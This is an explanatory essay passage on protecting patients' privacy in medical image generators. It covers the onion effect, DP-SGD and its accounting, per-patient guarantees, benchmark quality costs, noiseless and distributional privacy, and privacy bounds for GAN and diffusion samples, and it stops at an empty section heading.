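A hospital might run these attacks on its own model, then retrain it without the patients whose scans are easiest to identify. *The Privacy Onion Effect* reports a test of this idea on CIFAR-10, with image classifiers rather than generators. The researchers trained 200,000 small classifiers on random halves of the dataset to measure how exposed each of the 50,000 images was, then removed the 5,000 most exposed.

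Before the removal, the attack identified 1.5 per cent of the training images at a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent. Leaving the 5,000 most exposed images out of the count lowered this to 0.1 per cent, so the researchers expected about that figure after retraining without them, but it was 0.6 per cent. Images that had been safe were now exposed because the outliers that had hidden them were gone. The researchers call this the *onion effect*, since removing one layer of exposed images uncovers another.

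The study ruled out several other explanations. Removing 5,000 random images made almost no difference, so the smaller training set was not the cause. Removing the most exposed images in 50 rounds of 100 gave nearly the same result as removing them all at once. The researchers also replaced the 5,000 most exposed images with unusual images from another collection, but this did not protect the remaining images, apparently because the new images were too different to hide them.

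Removing duplicates is a sensible precaution against near-copies, but it can also make the remaining image easier to identify. For the five images most affected, removing one or two duplicates raised the attacker's advantage over guessing by an average of 42 percentage points. A patient's repeat scans would not hide the patient the way duplicates can hide an image, because a hospital normally adds or withdraws all of a patient's scans together, which gives the attacker a larger difference to detect.

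The researchers did not test generators, so the size of the effect in them is unknown. But the cause they identify is not specific to classifiers, and Alice's implant was likewise less exposed when other patients had the same one. If the effect holds for generators, a hospital would need to repeat its audit whenever a patient withdraws.

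## What does differential privacy promise for each image, and at what cost?

With differential privacy (DP), a hospital sets a limit before training on what any attack on its generator can achieve, and trains in a way that respects that limit. If it instead attacks the generator, retrains it and attacks it again, it only ever responds to the last attack. The DP limit does not depend on the other patients, so it stays the same if those who share Alice's implant withdraw and the hospital retrains. However, training with DP makes the generated images worse, sometimes much worse.

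### How DP-SGD works

At each step of ordinary training, the program takes a batch of images and computes a *gradient* for each image, which is a list of the small changes to the network's weights that would most reduce the error on that image. It then changes the weights by the average of these gradients. An unusual image often has a very large gradient because the network predicts it badly, so an image from a patient like Alice can change the weights more than an ordinary patient's image does.

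DP-SGD alters the step in two places:

ḡᵢ = gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C)

new weights = old weights − (η/B) · (Σ ḡᵢ + σC·z)

gᵢ is the gradient of image i, ‖gᵢ‖ is its length, B is the batch size and η sets the step size. The first line *clips* the gradient to a length of at most C. If C is 1 and Alice's gradient has length 5, the program divides it by 5, but it leaves a gradient of length 0.3 unchanged. The second line adds noise. In that line, z is a list of random draws from a standard bell curve, one per weight, and σ is the *noise multiplier*.

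Suppose an attacker sees the result of one such step and wants to know whether Alice's X-ray was in the batch. The sums with and without her X-ray differ by one clipped gradient, which has length at most C, and the noise has standard deviation σC in every direction. The attacker therefore has to decide which of two bell curves the result came from. Their centres are at most 1/σ standard deviations apart, so with σ = 5 the curves overlap almost entirely.

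This argument doesn't depend on any property of X-rays. It holds whether Alice's scan is typical, unique, or designed to have the largest possible effect, even if the attacker already has every other image in the batch. Because all the randomness comes from the program's own draws, the hospital only has to check its own software. The tests for copying needed a condition on the population, such as regularity, that nobody could check for rare patients.

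Dockhorn and colleagues give the condition for a single step, which in units where C = 1 is σ² > 2 ln(1.25/δ)/ε². For ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, σ has to be about 9.7. A short training run might take 1,830 steps, and simply adding up 0.5 for each of them would give ε = 915, which is too large to guarantee any meaningful privacy.

The true total is far lower for two reasons. First, each batch is a random sample, so with batches of 4,096 from 45,000 images, any one image has a 9 per cent chance of being used in a given step. Second, each step adds fresh noise, so the distances between the bell curves combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Without any sampling, 100 steps at a distance of 0.1 would give a total distance of 1, not 10. A program called a privacy accountant calculates the total. Developers usually choose ε and δ first, then use the accountant to find the smallest σ that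 achieves them.

Accountants generally calculate ε on the assumption that every image joins every batch by an independent random draw, and the result is only right if the training code works that way. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, point out that most training software instead shuffles the collection and cuts it into equal batches, because this is faster, and that most implementations still report ε as if the batches were drawn independently. Shuffling has weaker provable guarantees, so a hospital's model may have a larger ε than the one reported.

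### What an attacker can still do at a given ε

The definition of DP converts directly into limits on membership inference. Let S be the event that an attack, run on the finished model, concludes that Alice was in the training set. With her in it, the probability of S is the attack's true-positive rate (TPR), and without her it is the false-positive rate (FPR). So

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

The same inequality applied to the opposite conclusion, that she was not in the set, gives another limit:

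TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − FPR − δ)

The table shows whichever limit is lower, leaving out δ.

| ε | Most training images an attack can identify at 1% false positives | The same at 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.07% |
| 4 | 55% | 0.55% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 30% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

At ε = 1, an attacker can do little better than guess whether an image was in the training set. At ε = 8, the guarantee permits an attack that identifies nearly every training image while wrongly flagging only 1% of other images. Such an attack would be more successful than the strongest published attack on VAR-d30, a model with no privacy protection. Much of the research on private image generators reports results at ε = 10, an even weaker guarantee.

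Real attacks on models trained at such values do much less damage than the table allows. Sebag and colleagues' attack on a diffusion model trained at ε = 10 did only somewhat better than guessing. This is partly because ε and δ are a crude summary of the protection. Mahloujifar, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes*, describe the pair as a straight line drawn underneath a curve that gives the best attack at every false-positive rate. If a hospital added all its noise in one Gaussian step with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the two bell curves would be about 1.67 standard deviations apart, and the best possible attack would identify about 25 per cent of training images at a 1 per cent false-positive rate. Training over many sampled steps gives a somewhat different curve. A hospital that knows its curve could publish it, which would make the privacy claim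 stronger and easier to read.

Ertan and van Dijk use the same curve to ask how little noise a developer can add. They consider one pass through the data in M shuffled batches, and an attacker who sees every noisy update. If σ is below 1/√(2 ln M), the attacker does substantially better than guessing. With 1,000 batches the threshold is about 0.27, and below it an attacker can be right about 72 per cent of the time for both members and non-members. A million batches would lower the threshold only to 0.19. In their experiments, noise at the threshold already reduced the model's accuracy noticeably.

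They attribute this to the assumed attacker, not the algorithm. The standard accounting assumes an attacker who sees every update, so the hospital's calculated guarantee is no stronger if it releases only the finished weights or only a folder of pictures, even though either reveals far less.

### One image, one patient, one family

Almost all the research on private image generators treats one image as one record. *DPImageBench* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of twelve methods, defines neighbouring datasets as differing in a single image, as do the studies it compares. If Alice has forty scans in the collection, removing her takes forty such changes, and each can multiply a probability by up to e^ε. At ε = 1 the combined multiplier can reach e^40, which is more than 10¹⁷. The guarantee still holds for each scan, but it doesn't establish whether anyone can find out that Alice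 was a patient.

The hospital can address this by treating each patient as one record. At each step the program samples patients instead of images, combines the gradients of all the images from one patient, and clips the combined gradient once. The argument about the two bell curves then holds for patients instead of images. The drawback is that 100,000 scans of 2,500 patients become only 2,500 records, and each record has to take part in training far more often. But the guarantee then covers all of a patient's images together, which is what patients care about. A medical privacy claim is hard to interpret at any ε if it doesn't state whether it protects single images or whole patients.

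Camelyon, the medical collection in DPImageBench, has 337,340 small images, each a patch cut from a microscope slide of lymph-node tissue. One patient can account for a great many of these images, so a guarantee that covers one image implies very little protection for the patient.

Some researchers instead narrow the unit of protection to part of an image. Mahloujifar and colleagues give the example of a generator trained on photographs of cars, where only the licence plates are private. Their *feature differential privacy* limits how much the model's output can change when one image is swapped for another with the same public part. They tested it on photographs of animal faces, treating a blurred version of each as public.

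They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features that a standard network detects in real and generated pictures. Lower is better, and a perfect match scores 0. At ε = 8, the FID was 286.7 with ordinary DP and 101.9 when the blurred versions were treated as public.

The improvement weakens protection against membership inference. Mahloujifar and colleagues say that feature DP does not necessarily limit membership inference, because the public part may identify somebody on its own, and they advise against using the public features from their experiments in practice. A blurred chest X-ray would probably still show the outline of Alice's heart and the position of her pacemaker.

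### Relatives, and facts about everyone

*No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (Kifer and Machanavajjhala, 2011) proves that no useful method can keep a sensitive fact hidden under every possible distribution of the data. The paper disputes the common explanation that DP protects a person whatever the attacker knows and wherever the data came from. If a method's output reliably distinguishes some datasets from others, one can construct a population in which the sensitive fact determines which of those datasets the hospital holds. An attacker with no prior knowledge of the fact can then learn it from the output with near certainty.

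The proof uses an artificial population, but the same problem can arise in a family. Suppose Bob lives with nine relatives, and a contagious disease infects either all ten of them or none. A clinic publishes the number of infected people at the address, adding Laplace noise of scale 1, which gives ε = 1 when each person is one record. The true number is 0 or 10, and the noise is usually about 1. Anyone who guesses "infected" when the published number is above 5, and "not infected" otherwise, will be right about Bob more than 99 per cent of the time, even though ε = 1 is supposed to limit that accuracy to 73 per cent.

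Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2020) replied in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* that the two figures measure different things. One is how the published number differs between worlds where Bob is ill and worlds where he is well. His relatives' records also differ between those worlds, so limiting this difference requires an assumption about how the records are related, such as independence. The other is the effect of changing Bob's entry in the file and leaving every other entry as it is. DP limits that effect to a factor of e^ε for every data distribution, however strongly the records depend on each other.

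In their terms, DP limits what Bob's record *causes*, while the attacker in the example uses a *correlation*. I think this settles the dispute about the definition, but that Kifer and Machanavajjhala are still right about the slogan.

A hospital can therefore promise Alice that including her scan will make little difference to what anyone can learn about her, but not that nobody will learn anything about her from the model. If her identical twin is in the collection and both have the same rare malformation, Alice gains little privacy by refusing to take part. When a study recruits whole families, as research on inherited disease does, the natural unit of privacy is the family, so the noise has to hide all its members together. Other definitions of privacy allow for correlated records. Mahloujifar and colleagues describe one, *inferential privacy*, but know of no training algorithm that satisfies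 it while using public features.

Differential privacy (DP) is designed to leave facts about the whole population visible, such as the finding that smoking causes cancer, including facts a hospital might prefer to keep private. Mahloujifar and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can infer overall properties of a dataset, such as the share of men and women, and separate privacy definitions exist for hiding those properties. If a hospital trains a generator on images of patients from an HIV clinic, DP won't hide that the images came from people with HIV. It limits how well anyone can tell that a particular patient was one of them.

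### The price in picture quality

DP-SGD adds random noise to every weight, so the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights. With C = 1 and σ = 1, the noise has a length of about 1,950 in a network of 3.8 million weights and about 8,900 in a network of 80 million. The sum of 4,096 clipped gradients has a length of at most 4,096, and usually much less, because the gradients point in different directions. In the larger network, the noise is therefore more than twice as long as the sum can be. This puts large networks at a disadvantage, although they normally make the best pictures.

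The team that recovered 94 training images from Stable Diffusion in 2023 made an early attempt to train its own CIFAR-10 models with DP-SGD. Training failed every time, even at ε of around 50, and it also failed with clipping alone or noise alone.

Dockhorn and colleagues had already trained diffusion models with differential privacy on simpler images, using small networks and a technique they call *noise multiplicity*. Each training step uses a randomly chosen noise level, which makes the gradients erratic. They used each image at many noise levels in the same step and averaged the results before clipping. Each image still makes only one clipped contribution, so the averaging takes more computing time but doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they reduced the best FID at ε = 1 from 56.2 to 23.4, and the accuracy of a classifier trained only on synthetic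 digits rose from 81.5 to 95.3 per cent. On CIFAR-10, their FID was still 97.7 at ε = 10.

Public data made the larger difference. In *Differentially Private Diffusion Models Generate Useful Synthetic Images*, Ghalebikesabi, Berrada and colleagues (2023) first trained a network of more than 80 million weights on ImageNet photographs without privacy protection, then fine-tuned it with DP-SGD on the sensitive images, in batches of up to 32,768. Their FID on CIFAR-10 was 9.8 at ε = 10. They also fine-tuned the model on images of lymph-node tissue, which looks very different from ImageNet photographs. A classifier trained on the resulting synthetic images detected cancer in real ones with 91.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 96.5 per cent for the best published result using real training images.

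These comparisons mix different networks, data and ways of scoring, so Gong and colleagues reran twelve methods under the same conditions. The table gives the accuracy on real images of classifiers trained on the synthetic ones, with ε = 1 before the slash and ε = 10 after it. The faces are from CelebA, where the classifier has to tell men from women, and the tissue images are from Camelyon. All images were 32 × 32 pixels.

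| Method | CIFAR-10 | Faces | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dockhorn and colleagues' method, no public data | 28.9 / 36.8 | 74.5 / 91.8 | 80.6 / 79.5 |
| PDP-Diffusion (ImageNet first, then DP-SGD) | 59.3 / 70.1 | 89.4 / 94.0 | 85.2 / 84.8 |
| PrivImage (only the most similar 5% of ImageNet first) | 74.5 / 78.4 | 90.8 / 92.0 | 82.8 / 82.9 |
| DP-LoRA (ImageNet first, then DP-SGD on a few added weights) | 64.6 / 77.2 | 87.0 / 92.0 | 84.1 / 87.0 |
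| Private Evolution (no training on the sensitive images) | 64.6 / 75.3 | 70.5 / 74.2 | 63.3 / 64.9 |
| Real images, no DP | 93.1 | 97.7 | 87.7 |

In the tissue column, DP-LoRA at ε = 10 scores within a point of real images, but the task has only two answers, the patches are tiny, and the guarantee covers one patch. Scores are much lower for collections with many categories. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories with about 450 training images each, the best score was 15.4 per cent at ε = 1 (from Private Evolution) and 33.2 per cent at ε = 10 (from DP-LoRA), against about 75 per cent for real images. A hospital collection that covers many uncommon diagnoses is more like CIFAR-100 than Camelyon.

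In Private Evolution, a public model generates candidate pictures. Each sensitive image counts as one vote for the candidate most like it, and the program adds noise to the vote counts. The public model then produces variations on the winners, and the cycle repeats. Because each image has only one vote per round, a little noise hides it. The method depends on the public model already being able to draw something close to the sensitive images. It reached 75.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 but 36.8 on satellite photographs, where real images gave 97.5.

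Nearly every method does worse at higher resolution. Gong and colleagues generated the faces at three sizes with ε = 10, and the average FID rose from 87.5 at 32 × 32 pixels to 188.4 at 64 × 64 and 218.4 at 128 × 128. PrivImage's FID rose from 11.3 at the smallest size to 106.3 at the largest, where the accuracy of its classifier fell to 61.2 per cent, about the same as always guessing the more common sex. The networks in these tests were small, with 3.8 million weights, and larger ones might do better. But a typical CT slice has sixteen times as many pixels as the largest of these faces.

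The loss of quality also depends on the kind of generator. Arroyo Galende and colleagues compared three kinds on handwritten digits and two medical collections, and found that GANs and diffusion models kept their quality over a range of noise levels while variational autoencoders deteriorated faster.

The ε in a published result may also understate the privacy loss. Gong and colleagues found that several studies had chosen their best classifier by its score on the sensitive test images, which uses private data without accounting for it and inflates the reported accuracy. Correcting this lowered accuracy at ε = 1 by 1.3 or 4.5 percentage points on average, depending on the correction. Neither the benchmark nor the methods it covers count the privacy lost by trying out different settings. Gong and colleagues also left out one leading method, DP-Promise, because they concluded that it does not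 satisfy DP. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues list earlier generators whose privacy claims failed because of errors in the code or the proof. The guarantee needs no assumption about the patients, but someone has to check the proof and the code.

### How much did the private images teach the model?

When a generator is built on a large public model, a good score at a small ε can mean that it barely used the private images. *Decomposing Private Image Generation via Coarse-to-Fine Wavelet Modeling* (Bayrooti, Esteves and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that can be used to check this. Its method, DP-Wavelet, splits each picture into a coarse version, which holds the overall shapes and colours, and the fine detail. The method fine-tunes a public generator with DP on the coarse versions only, then uses the original public model to fill in the detail. The guarantee covers the whole picture because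 the step that fills in the detail uses no private images.

They compared it with DP-LDM, which fine-tunes parts of Stable Diffusion, on captioned everyday photographs (MS-COCO) and on celebrity faces (MM-CelebA-HQ). The table gives the FID.

| Training on the private images | Photographs, DP-LDM | Photographs, DP-Wavelet | Faces, DP-LDM | Faces, DP-Wavelet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2 | 23.1 | 64.7 | 54.5 |
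| ε = 1 | 12.8 | 20.1 | 25.9 | 39.4 |
| ε = 10 | 12.3 | 19.4 | 22.9 | 22.2 |
| Without DP | 12.2 | 15.5 | 25.7 | 18.2 |

DP-LDM's 12.8 on photographs at ε = 1 looks like strong privacy at almost no cost. But the public model scored 13.2 before it had seen any of the private photographs, probably because its own training data already covered pictures like these. The result shows that the task needed little private data. The faces are a better test, since none of the public models had specialized in faces. There the private images clearly helped, and DP-Wavelet's FID of 18.2 without DP became 22.2 at ε = 10 and 39.4 at ε = 1. (DP-LDM scored slightly better with DP at ε = 10 than without it, so differences of a few points should not count for much.)

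Scans differ more from public photographs than celebrity faces do, so a hospital should expect results no better than those for faces. It should report the public model's score alongside its own model's score, since it could have achieved the public model's score at ε = 0.

Bayrooti and colleagues base their design on the hypothesis that fine detail is generic and a public model can supply it. If the hypothesis is wrong, the privacy guarantee still holds, but the images will be worse. The hypothesis is plausible for skin texture. In radiology, however, the diagnosis may depend on fine detail, such as a hairline fracture or a very small nodule, and a model that learned its detail from web photographs would have to invent it. Bayrooti and colleagues also treat the captions as public, giving the example of clinical reports that a hospital can share, but the guarantee does not protect a patient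 whose report contains the sensitive information.

### Counting the privacy cost of sampling

All these methods except Private Evolution use the privacy budget on training. Hospitals that release only generated images might prefer to limit what those images reveal. *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (Cheng, Kim and Park, 2026) shows how to do this for one unusual kind of diffusion model.

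Cheng and colleagues start from the ideal denoiser, the weighted average of the training images that a perfectly trained network would compute. A formula can compute it directly from the images, without a network. Many sampling programs also add a little fresh random noise at every step from static to a clean picture. Cheng and colleagues use that noise for privacy, as DP-SGD uses the noise it adds to the gradients.

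For this they have to limit the influence of each image, so they make two changes to the formula. They clip each image's weighted contribution to a length of at most C. The original formula also divides by the sum of all the weights, which depends on the private images, and they divide by the number of images times a fixed public constant β instead. Adding or removing one image then moves the average by at most 2C/N, where N is the number of images. In a step of size Δt at noise level t, the two bell curves the attacker has to tell apart are at most

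μ = (2C / βN) · √(2Δt / t³)

standard deviations apart, and the steps combine as the square root of the sum of squares.

Because of the t³, the last steps lose the most privacy. With Cheng and colleagues' schedule of step sizes, halving the noise level roughly doubles the privacy loss of a step, and a picture acquires its recognizable content at low noise levels. When they used all of the training images in every step, generating a single recognizable picture required an ε of about 200. When they stopped early enough to keep ε near 1, the result was indistinguishable from noise.

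They therefore used a small random block of training images for each generated picture. They kept the same block throughout, because switching blocks pulled the picture towards different images at every step and it never settled. With blocks of 25 from CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, a given image has a 1 in 2,000 chance of influencing any one picture, but it will influence about 25 pictures in a release of 50,000. After the early and middle steps, they passed the unfinished picture to an ordinary network trained on public images, which adds no privacy loss.

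For 50,000 released pictures in the style of CIFAR-10, the paper reports an FID of 27.1 with ε of at most 11.4. For 64 × 64 pixel faces, the FID was 25.7 with ε of at most 6.8. DP-LDM has reached FIDs of 8.4 and 14.3 on the same collections at ε = 10, so the new method gives worse pictures on both, with a slightly weaker guarantee on CIFAR-10 and a stronger one on the faces. A common fast approximation gives ε of 10 and 5 for the two releases, below the certified limits. The CIFAR-10 result uses δ = 10⁻⁵, which is half of 1/N and less strict than it should be, though the paper also reports results for a much smaller δ.

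The guarantee covers the images this sampler releases, up to the number included in the privacy accounting. It does not cover the diffusion models that hospitals train. Extending it to them would require knowing how much a trained network's prediction can change when one image is removed from the training set, and nobody can calculate that for a modern network. Cheng and colleagues leave the problem open.

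They do show that the two kinds of denoiser push the picture in nearly the same direction for about the first half of the process, then diverge. They also ran a membership attack on a neural denoiser trained on all of CIFAR-10. The attack succeeded only 50.7 per cent of the time at a middle noise level, but the accounting for their own sampler with small blocks would have allowed at most 50.3 per cent. The difference is unsurprising, since the network had learned from every image and the sampler uses only a few at a time. A hospital that has already trained an ordinary diffusion model on its scans therefore cannot use this accounting to assign an ε to its generated images.

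## Can randomness in the data itself protect a person without added noise?

DP-SGD harms picture quality because the training program has to supply all the randomness that hides a patient. The privacy proof requires this because it allows for an attacker who already has every other record in the training set. A stranger who downloads a hospital's generator has almost none of those records, and that uncertainty may hide Alice without added noise, as it did when ten other patients shared her implant. Several groups have tried to prove privacy guarantees based on this kind of uncertainty.

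### Other people's records as noise

Bhaskar, Bhowmick and colleagues (2011), in *Noiseless Database Privacy*, define a guarantee for exact statistics. They treat the dataset T as a random draw from a stated distribution. Let f be the statistic that the hospital publishes, and Aux whatever the attacker already knows. Then f is ε-noiseless private if, for every person ℓ, any two values a and a′ that this person's record could have, and any set O of results,

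Pr[f(T) ∈ O | t_ℓ = a, Aux] ≤ e^ε · Pr[f(T) ∈ O | t_ℓ = a′, Aux]

The inequality looks like the one for DP, but the probability comes from the other patients' records, which the attacker can only guess at, rather than from the program's random choices.

In the simplest example, each record is a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and the hospital publishes only whether the total is odd or even. Whatever Alice's value is, "odd" and "even" remain equally likely, so ε = 0. The same statistic does not satisfy DP for any finite ε, because changing one record always changes the answer, and an attacker who knows all the other values can use it to work out Alice's.

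An average works in a similar way. Suppose a hospital publishes the exact mean of n records whose values have a standard deviation (spread) of σ. Chance typically moves that mean by σ/√n. If Alice's record is at distance d from the average, including it moves the mean by d/n. Her effect, measured against the chance variation, is therefore

(d/n) / (σ/√n) = d / (σ√n)

This plays the same role as the distance between the two bell curves in DP-SGD. The table assumes 10,000 records. It also assumes that the attacker knows Alice's record, the average and the spread, and initially sees a 50% chance that she is included.

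| Alice's distance from the average | Other records the attacker does not know | Distance between the bell curves | How often the attacker is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3σ | about 10,000 | 0.03 | 51% |
| 3σ | 100 | 0.3 | 56% |
| 300σ | about 10,000 | 3 | 93% |
| any | 0 | no limit | always |

A patient 3σ from the average is already unusual, but the variation among the other patients hides her almost completely. Someone with a yes-or-no feature that one person in 90,000 has is about 300σ from the average for that feature. DP-SGD would clip such a record's contribution before adding it to the sum, whereas an exact mean includes it in full.

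The last row is the case that DP assumes. An attacker who knows the other 9,999 records can multiply the mean by 10,000 and subtract those records to get Alice's value. *Towards Extending Noiseless Privacy* (2016) generalizes this. If the attacker knows a share γ of the records, only the remaining (1 − γ)n provide protection, and when γ reaches 1 the definition becomes ordinary DP.

### From one average to an image

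For sums of independent records, Bhaskar and colleagues prove that ε is at most of the order of (ln n)/n^(1/6) and δ of the order of 1/√n. The theorem does not specify the constants. If they were 1, 10,000 records would give an ε of about 2 and a δ of 0.01, which is a hundred times 1/n. The definition also allows δ to cover records with unusual values, so the guarantee may exclude the 1 per cent of patients who differ most from the rest.

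Bhaskar and colleagues warn that two carefully chosen exact answers can destroy the protection. Suppose the hospital publishes the mean of all 10,000 records, Alice withdraws, and the hospital publishes the mean of the remaining 9,999. Anyone can then compute her record from the two means. With DP, each release has its own noise and the two ε values add up. Bhaskar and colleagues obtain a similar rule only if enough of the dataset is new each time that each answer is safe even from an attacker who knows all the old records. But a hospital that retrains its generator every year would normally keep most of its old scans in the training set.

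If n records follow a bell curve, a hospital can publish up to n^(1/5) different weighted sums of them with proven privacy, provided the sums do not overlap too much. For 10,000 records, the proof covers six sums. Publishing the average of many X-rays takes 1,024 sums, one per pixel, even if the images are only 32 × 32 pixels.

The mean example shows why the number of values matters. Suppose each record holds k independent values, and Alice is σ from the average in each, which is a typical distance. The small shifts combine, and the distance between the bell curves becomes √(k/n). With 10,000 records and 100,000 values, it is about 3.2, and an attacker who has her record is right 94 per cent of the time even though nothing about her is unusual. This is essentially how Homer and colleagues recognized individuals in a DNA mixture, by adding up tiny differences at very many positions. The pixels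 of a scan are far from independent, so k is smaller than the number of pixels. But training a generator repeatedly adds up gradients with millions of entries, which gives an attacker much more to work with than one average image would.

### Comparing with a world without the record

Noiseless privacy also forbids some harmless statistics. *Coupled-Worlds Privacy* (Bassily, Groce and colleagues, 2013) gives an abstract example that is easy to adapt to a hospital. Suppose a hospital's scanner makes every image either slightly too dark or slightly too bright, and no outsider knows which. If the hospital publishes which it is, everybody learns something about Alice's scan, so the statistic violates noiseless privacy. But the hospital would have published the same thing without her scan.

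Bassily and colleagues therefore compare two worlds. In the real one, the hospital publishes F(X), computed from the whole dataset X. In the other, a program called a simulator sees only X₋ᵢ, the dataset without person i, and publishes a substitute for F(X). The statistic satisfies *distributional differential privacy* if some simulator can make the two results nearly indistinguishable, in the (ε, δ) sense, for every distribution in a stated class and anything the attacker might know under that distribution. In the scanner example, the simulator computes the same answer from the other scans. If the class contains every possible distribution, the definition is equivalent to DP.

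Their motivating example is Facebook publishing the exact average income of its users. This violates DP, but an attacker would need implausibly precise knowledge of millions of users to learn something about one other user. For such sums they prove a much stronger result than the earlier one: for any ε above zero, δ shrinks exponentially with the number of records the attacker does not know. The theorem requires the records to be independent and to lie in the same bounded interval, with a probability density above some fixed minimum everywhere in that interval. The records may share an average that nobody knows in advance.

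They also prove that a hospital can publish exact counts of patients in each category and satisfy the definition, provided it replaces every count below a threshold with zero and the attacker is slightly unsure how many patients there are. The threshold grows in proportion to log(1/δ)/ε². This protects patients with rare conditions by deleting them from the table, so it doesn't help a hospital that wants synthetic data for rare conditions.

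### What GAN samples guarantee by themselves

An image generator is much more complicated than a sum or a table. In *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples*, Lin, Sekar and Fanti (2022) ask what privacy protection there is when a hospital trains an ordinary GAN on m images, keeps the weights secret and releases n generated images.

They make three main assumptions. The discriminators must be varied enough to express the difference between any two generators the training could produce. Their outputs must stay within a fixed range, from −Δ to Δ. Their outputs must also change smoothly as their weights change. The argument then has four steps:

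1. Two training sets that differ in one of m images have nearly the same averages, so no discriminator can separate them by more than 2Δ/m.
2. If each GAN matches its own training set closely, the two generators are also nearly as close to each other, apart from a training error τ.
3. Because the discriminators can express any difference between generators, closeness in the discriminators' eyes implies that the two generators give similar probabilities to every picture. Releasing n pictures multiplies the remaining difference by n.
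4. A standard inequality converts this difference into a value of δ.

The result is

δ ≈ (n · Γ) / (ε(1 − e^−ε)) · (2Δ/m + τ)

where Γ measures how hard it is to express the differences between generators, and is 1 in a favourable case. If τ is negligible, δ is of the order of n/m.

This guarantee is very weak. If a hospital skipped the GAN and published n of its m real X-rays, chosen at random, each patient's X-ray would appear with probability n/m, so the procedure would satisfy DP with ε = 0 and δ = n/m. Lin and colleagues make the same comparison. With 100,000 X-rays and 10,000 released images, δ is 0.1 for publishing raw scans, while the GAN formula gives 0.32 at ε = 1, even with Γ and Δ equal to 1 and no training error. GANs may still leak less than raw publication, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. For a single picture and a very small ε, Lin and colleagues prove that no better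 rate than 1/m is possible.

The training error τ weakens the guarantee further because the formula does not divide it by m. With 10,000 pictures and ε = 1, δ stays below 1 only if τ is less than about 0.00006. Lin and colleagues treat the error as negligible in theory but acknowledge that it is hard to calculate for a real GAN. They conclude that meaningful protection requires a method such as DP-SGD.

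They also prove a separate bound on membership inference. The attacker can draw unlimited pictures from the generator but has no other data, and must decide whether one image came from the training set or from the population. Let r be the *total variation distance* between the generator's distribution and the population's, meaning the largest difference in the probability that the two give to any set of images. Then

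TPR ≤ FPR + r and AUC ≤ ½ + r − r²/2

If r = 0.1, the attack can identify at most 11 per cent of training images at a 1 per cent false-positive rate, and its AUC is at most 0.595. For GANs, the bound on r shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/4), where m is the number of training images, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many images.

This result sounds more useful than the first, but r is probably large for images, which makes the bound weak. If a program can tell generated X-rays from real ones 90 per cent of the time, r is at least 0.8, and the AUC bound rises to at least 0.98. The proof also assumes a particular formula for how likely training is to produce each possible generator. Under that formula, the training images look to the attacker like draws from the generator. Lin and colleagues consider this assumption unlikely to hold strictly in practice. The bound also applies only to an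 average over the training set, and one completely exposed patient among 100,000 would barely change that average.

### Guarantees for one record in one training set

*Per-instance Differential Privacy* (2017) applies the definition of DP to the actual training set and one person in it, rather than to every possible dataset. It limits only the difference between training with and without that person, so ε can differ for every patient. In linear regression, for example, a record's effect grows with how unusual its inputs are and how badly a model trained without it predicts its outcome. The largest value over all datasets and records is the ordinary ε.

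Wei, Kreačić and colleagues (2023), in *On the Inherent Privacy Properties of Discrete Denoising Diffusion Models*, derive such privacy bounds for diffusion models that generate tables. These models randomly replace entries with other categories, rather than adding numerical noise, and learn to undo the replacements. Wei and colleagues assume that the network is well trained and that generation closely reverses the noising process.

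The bound depends on how many other records resemble Alice's. Each has weight R^(−j), where j is the number of entries in which it differs from hers and R depends on the noise level. Early in generation, when the data are mostly noise, R is close to 1. At R = 1.01, a record that differs in three entries has weight 0.97, so nearly every record helps to hide hers. Near the end R is large, and at R = 100 the same record has weight one millionth. The ideal denoiser also gives significant weight to fewer records as the noise level falls.

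For one released record, δ rises from the order of 1/s² in the noisy stage to the order of 1/s at the end, where s is the size of the training set. Almost all the leakage occurs in the last few steps, as Cheng and colleagues found for their sampler. The final rate is the same as Lin and colleagues' rate for GANs and the rate for publishing raw records. Wei and colleagues show that this rate is not just the result of a loose proof. They construct a table in which all but two records are identical, and for one of those two, δ is at least 1/(6s) at ε = 0.04.

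Wei and colleagues also used the bound to find and remove the most exposed people in three public tables. On the Adult census table, removing them reduced the calculated leakage, while the accuracy of a classifier trained on the synthetic data fell from 81 to 78 per cent at worst. They did not see the onion effect there, but removals stopped helping after a certain point. They leave images to future work and expect the main idea of the proof to carry over, though some steps rely on the data being discrete.

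*Gradients Look Alike* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to DP-SGD, which does add noise. The standard accounting assumes that Alice's clipped gradient could have the maximum length C at every step. If its actual length is C/10, the two bell curves are only a tenth as far apart. Her privacy loss at each step also depends on the current weights, which vary between training runs, so Thudi and colleagues prove a new rule for adding up the steps. The new rule uses a kind of average over the models training is likely to reach, whereas the standard rule uses the worst possible model.

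The tests used classifiers of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, typically trained at ε = 10. Many images had a far smaller privacy loss than the standard accounting allows, sometimes by more than a factor of ten, mostly late in training. This helps explain why attacks on models trained with DP-SGD do so much worse than ε permits. Images that the model classified correctly had smaller privacy losses on average than those it got wrong. A patient with a rare condition is more likely to be misclassified, so the improved accounting is least useful for the people with the most to fear.

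Generators may gain less than classifiers. A classifier's gradient for an easy image can shrink almost to zero, but a diffusion model is trained to predict random noise, which it can never do perfectly, so its gradients probably stay larger. The calculation also takes a lot of computation, since Thudi and colleagues have to repeat the training several times to estimate the averages.

### Why the hospital cannot publish the results

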